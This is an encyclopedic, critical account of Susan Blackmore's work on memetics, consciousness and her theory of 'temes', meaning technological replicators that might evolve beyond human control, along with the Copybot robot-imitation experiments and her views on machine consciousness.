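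Blackmore answered that a replicator needs only enough copying accuracy for improvements to build up, as they clearly have in human culture. Perfect copying would leave no variation and therefore no evolution. She also thinks that accuracy increases when people copy instructions instead of products. For example, a cook who tries to reproduce a soup by tasting it will pass on any mistakes, which copying the recipe would avoid.

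Blackmore is right that perfect copying is too high a standard. But the growth of culture does not prove that memes are replicators, because there is another possible explanation. Aunger points to work by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, who showed that a population can preserve and even improve its traditions when individuals copy badly, as long as people tend to prefer the same versions. Blackmore would need separate evidence that accurate copying is responsible for the growth of culture.

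Critics also wanted memetics to make predictions. The biologist David Sloan Wilson pointed out that calling the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony a powerful meme explains nothing if the only evidence is that it is common. Blackmore agreed, and worked with Larry Bull and Nick Rose to measure its appeal independently of how common it was. They gave children aged four to eight a set of keys that played the first four notes of four symphonies. She expected the children to play the Beethoven most often, even if they liked another tune better. The experiment failed because every child old enough to do the task already knew the music.

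Blackmore had also predicted that robots able to imitate sounds would develop a language, and that the brain areas that grew most in human evolution would be the ones used for imitation. By 2010 she thought that robot experiments and brain scans had confirmed both predictions. But neither result favours her theory over its rivals. The robot experiments show that a language can arise without benefiting its users, but not that human language arose that way. Brain scans show what an area does today, which does not explain why it grew.

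### What became of memetics

In the 2010 chapter, Blackmore admitted that there was "no thriving science of memetics" and that it was "still too early to say" how its predictions would fare. The field's electronic journal ran from 1997 to 2005. Aunger knew of only one limited body of research based on memes, on changes in birdsong, and predicted that memetics would probably never become an empirical science.

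Opinion has changed little since. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who had criticised *The Meme Machine* in *Nature* in 1999, still called the approach "misguided" in *An evolutionary psychology book that shows the discipline's value* (2020), on his website. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, in *The Case for Memetics*, defended it as a framework that could include the other theories of cultural evolution, but he too had "serious misgivings". Blackmore wrote less about memes after 2010, according to her list of publications on the subject. The word "meme" became far more popular than the theory, mostly as a name for jokes and pictures that people share online.

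She returned to the dispute in an encyclopedia chapter, *Gene and Meme* (2024). Radim Chvaja had argued in 2020 that memetics failed because its supporters were preoccupied with units. Blackmore replied that it was mostly the critics who worried about them. She also described a study that applied memetics to the European witch-hunts, which killed an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 people. Steije Hofhuis and Maarten Boudry (2018) asked who benefited from the hunts. They found that the persecutors in the German city of Trier made no money from the trials, which were slow and expensive, and that the hunts there tore whole communities apart. They concluded that beliefs about witches had evolved in ways that helped the beliefs spread, at the expense of the people who held them.

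The study is a better argument for memetics than the Beethoven experiment, because it starts from a question the theory suggests and tests the usual answers against historical records. But it does not settle the dispute over replicators, because researchers who reject memetics also accept that harmful beliefs can spread. Boyd and his colleague Peter Richerson have occasionally used the term "selfish meme" themselves.

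### Leaving the University of the West of England

Two years after *The Meme Machine* appeared, Blackmore resigned as a reader at UWE, following a year of unpaid leave. Times Higher Education's *Academic quits over rise in bureaucracy* (2001) reported her complaints about "mindless meetings", timesheets and having to justify every lecture by its aims and outcomes. She also said that universities had expanded too quickly, devaluing degrees and demoralising teachers, and that too many students were struggling.

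The newspaper presented this as a move into the media, but Blackmore's own account in the *Independent*, *Why I'm leaving* (2002), emphasises her wish for time to read, think and write, especially about consciousness. She hoped that television, radio and journalism would pay for it. She gave up a reliable salary, a pension and sick pay, and described herself as "an academic with no job".

According to her CV, Blackmore was a visiting lecturer at the University of the West of England (UWE) from 2001 to 2009 and then became a visiting professor in the School of Psychology at the University of Plymouth, a title she still holds. A visiting post formally links an outside scholar to a department and usually involves some lectures or joint research. It is not normally salaried or permanent, and it is different from holding a professorship, or chair. Blackmore therefore wrote most of her books on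 consciousness independently, without a laboratory or a regular research budget.

### The books on consciousness

The largest of them is a textbook, *Consciousness: An Introduction*, which Blackmore was already writing when she left UWE. It came out in 2003 and covers the philosophy, psychology and neuroscience of consciousness, including free will, the self, animal minds and altered states. Her daughter Emily Troscianko became co-author with the third edition in 2018, and the fourth came out in 2024. *Consciousness: A Very Short Introduction* (2005, revised in 2017) covers many of the same topics for general readers.

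*Conversations on Consciousness* (2005) collects interviews with leading philosophers and scientists in the field, including some who reject Blackmore's views, so readers can compare their answers directly. *Ten Zen Questions* (2009), reissued in 2011 as *Zen and the Art of Consciousness*, is more personal. Blackmore had trained for years with John Crook, a Zen teacher in Bristol, and the book describes what happened when she meditated on questions such as "Am I conscious now?" Such reports cannot establish how the brain works, since nobody else can check them, but "Am I conscious now?" became the starting point of her theory.

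### From illusionism to mental models

Blackmore calls herself an illusionist about consciousness. She told Hunt that an illusion is something that exists but is "not what it seems to be". People often think she is denying that she has experiences, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch challenged her on this at the Tucson conference in 2024. She said Koch had misunderstood. She prefers the word "delusionism" because she thinks the mistake is in people's theories about experience, above all the theory that the brain produces something extra called consciousness.

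She set out these mistakes in the article "Delusions of consciousness" (2016). The central one comes from introspection. When people ask themselves whether they are conscious now, they start paying attention, and the answer is always yes. They conclude that they were conscious in the same way a moment earlier, and that a continuous stream of experience runs through their waking life. But asking the question may have changed what was going on. Blackmore likes the psychologist William James's comparison of introspection to turning up the gas light quickly to see how the darkness looks. If she is right, neuroscientists who look for the brain activity that produces consciousness are looking for something that does not exist.

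Blackmore had suggested an answer to the question of what experience is in a 1986 conference paper, "What it's like to be a mental model", which grew out of the same ideas as her theory of out-of-body experiences. She could not say then what a mental model was, but she now thinks that predictive processing, a recent theory of the brain, explains it. In this theory, groups of brain cells constantly guess what signals they will receive next and correct the guesses when they are wrong. What a person sees or hears is the brain's current best guess about the world, and this changing set of guesses is the model.

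In an April 2025 interview with Tony Sobrado for *The Montréal Review*, Blackmore applied this to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's question, "What is it like to be a bat?" She answered that it is not like anything to be a bat, because a bat is a physical object; it is only like something to be the bat's model of itself and its surroundings. In the summary of a lecture she gave that month, listed in *Conference Papers, Lectures, Workshops and Retreats*, she wrote that physical bats, people and AIs cannot be conscious, and that "only their currently active mental models can be".

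On this view, a single brain has many experiences at once, because it runs many models. A person can report only those that become linked to the brain's model of itself. The others are still experiences, but they do not belong to anyone's idea of "me". Experience may also be very common. Blackmore has called her position a kind of panpsychism (the view that consciousness is everywhere) limited to models. Her position differs greatly from that of most illusionists, who want to explain why people believe in an inner experience without assuming that there is one.

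Sobrado raised an objection that philosophers such as David Chalmers would make. A brain could build a detailed model of a tree and use it to avoid walking into the trunk without feeling anything, so the brain's model-building does not explain why any model comes with experience. Blackmore replied that this question only arises for people who think that a physical object produces experience. In her view, experience is the description that the model contains, so nothing is left to explain.

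Her reply removes the gap by definition. Chalmers could accept everything she says about prediction and still ask why being a description should feel like something, when being a description in a book presumably does not. She excludes books because their descriptions are not active, but she has not explained why activity would make a difference. Blackmore acknowledges this weakness, and told Sobrado that she did not know "whether this leap really works".

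### Journalism, broadcasting and recent work

Blackmore was already writing for newspapers before she went freelance, with a column in the *Independent* every six weeks from 1996 to 1999, according to her list of publications. She began blogging for the *Guardian*'s opinion site in March 2006, started answering readers' questions each month in *BBC Focus* magazine in 2009, and has also blogged for *Psychology Today*. In 2001 she explained memes on American television in an interview for the PBS series *Evolution*, and her radio work includes *What's in a meme?* (2011) for BBC Radio 4.

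In her journalism, Blackmore often argues for the same conclusions as in her books. Every year the website Edge asked a group of scientists and writers one question. In 2005, when it asked what they believed but could not prove, she answered that people can live happily and morally without believing in free will. In 2014 she chose the search for the "neural correlates of consciousness" as the scientific idea most ready for retirement. She has also been frank about using drugs, and in 2005 the *Daily Telegraph* published her article under the headline "I take illegal drugs for inspiration".

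She has remained active into her mid-seventies. In July 2025 she presented her theory of mental models at the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, in Crete, and at the end of the year she gave three online lectures for a New York organisation. On 29 January 2026 she spoke at Exeter College, Oxford, on why people are deluded about consciousness. In March she joined her daughter and the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger at a workshop in Durham to discuss their recent books. Her website announced an appearance with Dawkins in Bristol on 6 June, part of his speaking tour 50 years after *The Selfish Gene*.

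## Writing on technology and artificial intelligence, 2008 to 2026

Blackmore came to artificial intelligence (AI) through memetics, not computer science. She wanted to know whether digital information had become a third replicator, after genes and memes. For years she had counted websites and high-tech goods as memes, along with songs and recipes, because she saw no principled way to separate them. She changed her mind while writing *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose*, a chapter for a NASA book about culture in the universe, which she submitted in December 2007 and which was published in 2010. In it she called information that technology copies outside human brains "temes", short for technological memes. She introduced the idea to a wide audience in February 2008 at TED, a conference of short lectures then held in California.

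### From memes to temes

Blackmore separated temes from memes because she thought each had begun in the same way, when something that one replicator produced became the copying machinery for the next. Genes build bodies that carry and protect them. Our ancestors' bodies became the machinery that copies memes when they began to imitate. People then built machines to store and spread their memes, and some of these machines are now starting to copy and sort information themselves.

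She calls humans a "Pandoran species", after the woman in Greek myth whose box released the world's evils. She thinks every new replicator is dangerous because it spreads however much it harms the creatures that copy it. Memes might have killed off early humans by driving their brains to grow too large for safe childbirth. Temes might kill off modern humans by using up the planet's energy and resources.

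At TED she applied this to life on other planets. In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake had proposed an equation for the number of civilisations in our galaxy able to communicate with us. Blackmore offered another, which leaves out intelligence and counts replicators:

N = n × fR1 × fR2 × fR3 × L

Here N is the number of such civilisations and n is the number of planets in the galaxy. fR1 is the fraction of planets where a first replicator survives, fR2 the fraction of those where a second survives, and fR3 the fraction of those where a third does. L is the fraction of a planet's life for which the third replicator lasts. She acknowledged that nobody knows most of these values. She suggested that the danger of each step might explain why we have not heard from other civilisations, although life may simply be rare.

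The name "teme" caused trouble from the start. On her web page *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes*, Blackmore complained that people, including *Wired* magazine, confused it with "team", and she asked for alternatives. *New Scientist* joined the search in July 2009, just before it published her article *Evolution's Third Replicator* (2009). Dozens of suggestions arrived. She tried "treme" a couple of times, went back to "teme" in 2013, and switched to "treme" in 2014 as "a little memetic experiment" to see which word would do better. A year later, she was using "temes" again in the *Guardian*.

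### Why human values cannot simply be built in

Blackmore gave a full version of the argument in *Temes*, an essay published by the *New York Times* in August 2010. An online forum of the National Humanities Center in the United States also ran it for debate. Evolution needs copying, variation and selection. Computers already copied information far more accurately than people do. People still did most of the varying and selecting, but some programs were recombining old texts into new essays and poems, and search engines were selecting which pages people saw. Once machines do all three, she argued, their information must evolve without us, and the versions copied most will spread whether they help people or harm them.

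In September 2015 she applied this to machine ethics in a *Guardian* article, which the Ghanaian site Adomonline reprinted as *It's too late to give machines ethics*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, had called for a debate on what values machines should have. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wanted any machine more intelligent than humans to have goals compatible with our survival. Blackmore thought both had mistaken the threat by focusing on individual machines. She was worried about the whole network of phones, servers and software, in which programs copy and alter information and pass it on to other programs. Replicators "do not care because they cannot care", she wrote, so nobody can give human values to such a system.

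Her 2015 essay for Edge, *The Next Replicator*, gives two further reasons. People imagine that they are intelligent designers who can decide how machines will think, although their own intelligence evolved without a designer. And even if they saw what was happening, they would not stop it, because they want what the technology gives them.

The weakest step in Blackmore's argument is from "selfish" to "beyond control". Genes are selfish in exactly her sense, yet farmers have shaped wheat and cattle for thousands of years by choosing which plants and animals reproduce. Whether people can control a replicator depends on who does the selecting. In her replies to the 2010 debate, Blackmore accepted that people can affect evolution, as genetic engineers do, but said that nobody can control such a vast process from inside it. That is plausible for the internet as a whole, but less so for a single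 AI system, which its makers can test, retrain or withdraw. Her argument also does not remove Bostrom's worry, since a powerful machine with bad goals would be dangerous whether or not tremes were evolving around it.

Blackmore has also changed her account of how far the process has gone, without pointing to new evidence. In 2008 she wrote that Earth already had three replicators. In 2010 she guessed that the amount of information that machines copied, varied and selected was "tiny but growing". In October 2014, in the summary of a Cologne lecture, *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness* (2014), she said she did not know whether any information was yet copied, varied and selected without human help. Eleven months later, she wrote in the *Guardian* that all three processes were in place and that temes were evolving "way beyond our control". Her main example was Google, although she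 admitted that people had designed the software and typed in the searches. She was more cautious again by 2018, when she described the emergence of tremes as both a belief and a speculation in the summary of a Melbourne lecture, *Memes and tremes from biology to the future of AI* (2018).

In Cologne she explained that the question is hard to settle because people would not see information that was evolving entirely among machines. The only sign would be its use of energy and computing power. In 2010 she had asked whether any expert could measure how much of the world's storage holds information that no human has ever seen. Such a measurement would help, but it would not be enough, because backups and automatic records fill a great deal of storage without competing to be copied.

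### People as mitochondria

Blackmore draws her picture of the human future from cell biology. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, were free-living bacteria until a larger cell absorbed them long ago. They gave up their independence, and the host stopped producing its own energy, which left it free to specialise in other things. Biologists call this mutually beneficial arrangement endosymbiosis.

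In the comparison, people are the mitochondria and the network of machines is the larger cell. People build the hardware, run the power stations and supply the data, while more and more of the thinking happens in the machines. Nobody has to force people to do this, because they will keep supplying the system in order to have their phones. In the Cologne summary, Blackmore imagined people busy with their ordinary lives and no more able to understand the intellectual action than a mitochondrion is to understand the animal it lives in.

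This fate is mild compared with some of the futures she listed in the NASA chapter. Temes might destroy all life and themselves, or kill off humans but leave the bacteria and insects. Machines might learn to repair and copy themselves and then survive alone. She also allowed for a stable partnership among all three replicators, and for people and machines merging through brain implants.

The comparison explains how a species could lose its independence through a series of trade-offs that each seemed worthwhile, but it is less convincing as a forecast. Mitochondria pass from parent to offspring inside the cell, so they do well only if the cell does. Nothing ties people and machines together in this way. In the NASA chapter, Blackmore herself noted that parasites tend to be more dangerous when they spread between unrelated hosts than when they pass down the generations. Digital information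 spreads from anyone to anyone, so on her reasoning a comfortable partnership is far from guaranteed. Machines also still depend on people much more than people depend on machines, so humans have bargaining power that mitochondria lack.

### The critics of 2009 and 2010

The *New Scientist* article drew quick criticism. The biologist Larry Moran called the idea pseudoscience, as David Galbraith reported on his blog. The philosopher of biology John Wilkins objected in more detail in *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009). Wilkins had once been a meme enthusiast but had come to think that evolution does not need replicators. Like other critics of memetics, he argued that culture mostly lacks the discrete units and accurate copying of genes. Dawkins had given the example of wearing a baseball cap backwards, and Wilkins asked how many degrees of turn count as "backwards".

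Wilkins preferred the term "reproducers", which the philosopher James Griesemer used for things that produce offspring resembling themselves through a whole cycle of development. DNA alone in a test tube copies nothing, because it needs a cell. Machines that reproduced would evolve if people built them, but every new species is a new way of evolving, and Wilkins saw no reason to treat machine evolution as a great third step.

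His complaint about accuracy is a stronger objection to memes than to temes, because computer files are digital and machines copy them almost perfectly. His point about whole systems is harder to answer, because a file cannot spread without chips, electricity and people to maintain both. It is therefore misleading to describe the information as evolving alone. Blackmore agreed that temes still depend on people, but expected self-repairing computers and self-maintaining power stations to end that dependence.

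Readers of the 2010 essay asked her what made temes new. Hans-Cees Speel pointed out that laws and institutions also escape their creators' control, and saw no "third" layer. Ilya Nosyrev asked why stone axes, which toolmakers copied and gradually improved, were not temes too. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, argued that the internet mostly held digital versions of ordinary human culture, such as newspapers, gossip and photographs. He thought it too early to coin a word because no technology yet had enough power and autonomy to justify one.

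In her published reply Blackmore conceded that she had not been clear, and that she too had wondered for years whether digital information was just more memes. She offered two definitions of a teme, either "information copied, varied and selected by machine" or the replicator involved when machines copy, vary and select *digital* information. Stone axes, laws and institutions are not temes under either definition, because people do the copying and selecting.

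The reply answered Speel and Nosyrev well, but it narrowed the idea considerably. In 2008 Blackmore had treated the information in books and phones as the beginning of the third replicator. Under the new definitions, a printed book no longer counted, and neither did almost anything on the internet at the time. She said the real test would be whether the idea led to useful predictions. The essay contains one possible prediction, that machines would demand ever more energy as temes spread. But energy use would also rise if people bought more of a service they liked, so a rise would not show that a new replicator was responsible.

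### Robots that imitate each other

Winfield was also interested because his group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory had built robots that copied one another's movements, inspired by a thought experiment about imitating robots, or "Copybots", in Blackmore's *The Meme Machine*. Blackmore did not run the original experiments, but she and Winfield later described the work and planned its next stage in *Experiments in artificial culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2022), a paper for a Royal Society journal.

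The Copybots were small machines with two wheels, a low-resolution camera and eight short-range sensors. The researchers gave each one a starting "dance", such as a triangle with 15-centimetre sides. The robots then took turns performing and watching. A watching robot had no access to the performer's program, so it had to work out the path from changes in the performer's size and position in its camera image, and then store its own version. Changes in the light, small differences between the robots and a third robot moving into view all caused mistakes. In the basic experiments, each robot chose at random which of its stored dances to perform next.

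In one run with two robots, the second robot copied a triangle so badly that it became an angular figure of eight. The next two copies happened to be accurate, and the figure of eight came to dominate both robots' memories. Over many rounds, the dances became easier for the robots to copy.

Robots with a limited memory produced more stable traditions than robots that remembered everything or nothing, which the researchers had not expected. In one run, four robots each kept only the last five dances they had learned. All the dances descended from one triangle and one square, and by the end 12 of the 20 in memory were closely related and descended from the triangle. Forgetting may therefore help a tradition to last. In a related series of experiments, robots that learned by trial and error learned faster when they could also copy more experienced robots, and copying mistakes sometimes made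 learning faster still.

The figure of eight shows why Blackmore does not expect copying to be perfect, since a bad copy created something new and two good copies preserved it. But because the robots chose at random, a dance could become common only by luck or by being easy to copy. The dances had no use, so they could not become better at anything. The basic experiments show how traditions form and change, but not the steady improvement that Blackmore wants memetics to explain.

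The Copybots also don't show that digital information will evolve. Their useful errors came from real cameras and wheels, whereas computers copy files almost perfectly. In 2010 a reader asked where variation in temes would come from, since a program with an error usually fails to run. Blackmore gave part of the answer in her 2024 encyclopedia chapter, where she wrote that programmers deliberately use randomness in evolutionary computing and in developing AI. The Copybots might be among the first teme machines under her broader definition of a teme, but not under the narrower one, because they copy movements rather than digital information.

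The next stage, still only a plan when Winfield and Blackmore wrote the paper, would use "Storybots". Each would have a "consequence engine", a simulator containing a model of the robot and its surroundings. The engine typically tests about 30 possible actions every half second and looks ten seconds ahead. Winfield's group had already used it in robots that had to pass each other like pedestrians. They passed smoothly four times out of five, and otherwise both stepped the same way and dithered, as people do. A Storybot would report one of its simulated actions aloud, for instance that turning left would make it hit the wall. A Storybot that heard this would simulate the same action and might later repeat the story, with mistakes.

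### After the arrival of chatbots

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave the general public a machine that writes essays and poems. *Tremes*, Blackmore's list of her work on the third replicator, has only one later entry, *The new evolution*, a one-page article that *New Scientist* published in September 2023. It makes the same basic argument as her earlier articles, starting from Dawkins's point that genes are not the only replicator and going on to memes.

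The evidence for one part of Blackmore's argument had become much stronger. In 2010 she could point only to minor programs that reshuffled old texts, and Winfield could fairly say that no technology was powerful enough to justify a new word. Cultural evolution researchers now study the same development without using her terms. Brinkmann (2023) describes image generators as a source of new cultural variety, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as a means of passing culture on.

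But machines have taken over variation faster than selection. People still ask most of the questions and decide which answers to keep or publish, and companies decide which models to train and release. Blackmore's definition requires machines to do the selecting as well. Her description fits cases where programs choose what other programs read and reuse. Most of what chatbots write still spreads because somebody wanted it, so by her account it is a meme.

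### Whether a machine could be conscious

When readers raised the question of machine consciousness in 2010, Blackmore answered that self-awareness was irrelevant to her argument, because evolution depends on what gets copied and not on whether the copier is aware. Robert Faught objected that computers only process symbols, and that understanding needs a conscious person. She replied that a machine could understand if it interacted enough with the physical world, and that consciousness added nothing.

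She addressed machine consciousness directly in Cologne in 2014. She argued that people believe in an inner self with consciousness and free will only because their brains build a model of one. A machine could therefore be conscious "in the way we are" only if it became as deluded as people are, by building a similar model of itself and attributing consciousness and free will to it. She expected such models to appear across the network, in forms that people could not follow.

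A robot with a consequence engine does not meet Blackmore's condition, because it models its own body and movements but does not represent itself as having an inner life. Chatbots are harder to judge, because the condition concerns what a machine represents, and its words alone cannot establish that. They learn from human writing, which is full of references to inner selves, so they can describe one convincingly whether or not they have a model of one.

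Her more recent theory is that only active mental models can be conscious. On this view, a physical machine cannot be conscious, but a model running in it might be, even without any idea of a self. A machine might therefore have some kind of experience without sharing the human delusion. This condition is easier to meet than the one she gave in 2014, and it came from her general theory of consciousness, not from anything particular to chatbots.

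In July 2025 Blackmore joined the philosophers David Chalmers and Robert Clowes on a panel at the "AI and Sentience" conference in Heraklion, Crete. The 2026 events on her list of talks concern consciousness and Dawkins's work, and none of their descriptions mentions AI.
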